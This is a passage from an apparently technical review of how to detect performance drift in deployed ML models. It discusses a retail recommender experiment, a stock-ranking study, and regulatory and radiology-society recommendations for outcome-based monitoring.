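Both hospital studies center on the pandemic, a disruption everyone knew about. They could show alarms that came with a loss of performance and alarms that did not, but they were unlikely to find a loss while the inputs looked normal. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that only a few recent publications describe monitoring systems in operation, so more evidence may be slow to come.

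### An online shop and a stock ranker

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The features are real, but the table has no outcome column, so they constructed labels from product similarity and then altered some of them. The experiment therefore tests injected shifts on real inputs and does not measure how often p(y|x) changes in online retail.

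The alterations left every row's features unchanged, so they could not have moved the inputs out of the mixture set. Nobody checked the natural variation between different parts of the table. The best detector still caught about 80% of the strongly altered segments, with 3% false alarms. It could detect them because it received the labels along with the features.

Pullu and colleagues say that in deployment the model's own output would replace the label. That would remove the advantage, because a fixed model's output would have been the same before and after the alterations, and the detector would have had no change to detect.

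All of the detectors also spiked in one segment where nobody had altered a label. Pullu and colleagues traced the spikes to real daytime traffic patterns, so a retailer relying on these alarms would have investigated when its customers shop.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, studied a model that ranked up to 100 US stocks related to AI by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. The historical simulation ran from 2016 to early 2025. The median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.091 up to the end of 2023 and 0.017 in the last 14 months.

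Sanderink compared several ways to recognize days on which the ranking would fail. The table gives the AUROC of two of them.

| Signal | Whole period | Last 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Market volatility index | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Index based mainly on past rankings' results | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Averages of the model's estimated errors, which use no new outcomes, reached only about 0.55 over the whole period. Even incomplete outcomes helped. A monitor that used returns from the first few days of each 20-day period raised its alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than one that waited for full results.

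Sanderink proves a bound like the one on the power of label-free tests and uses it to explain the poor result for the estimated errors. That explanation is plausible, but noise could also account for the result. There were fewer than 100 stocks on any day, and their prices tend to move together, so, as Sanderink also shows, an average over them is noisy however many stocks it includes. Such noise can make a detector fail even when the inputs have changed.

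The study did not check the mixture set either, and its ranking task has no classes from which to form one. The inputs also shifted in the last 14 months, so the change was not limited to the outcomes. Past results also have an advantage partly because a ranking that has done badly for weeks often continues to do badly. Recognizing bad days did not improve the strategy's return relative to its risk. Its ratio of return to volatility was 2.73 without the safeguards and 1.88 with them.

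### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

The FDA's 2025 request for public comment on managing performance drift sets no rule that requires manufacturers to collect outcomes or lets them monitor inputs instead. Kolla and colleagues want regulators to require regular performance audits, modeled on the surveillance of drugs after approval, with standards for acceptable drift.

In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand suggest that hospitals record the characteristics of the input data when they accept a model, and re-evaluate its performance when those characteristics change in relevant ways. If input changes were the only trigger, a lowered diagnostic threshold or a spoiled reagent would never prompt an evaluation.

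The societies therefore also recommend continuous comparison with the radiologist's final report as a surrogate for accuracy. The report serves as an approximate target label and usually arrives within days, so the comparison can reveal shifts that leave the inputs in the mixture set. But radiologists may see the model's output before they write the report. If they defer to it, agreement will stay high even as accuracy falls. To detect this, a hospital would need some reports from radiologists who had not seen the model's output.
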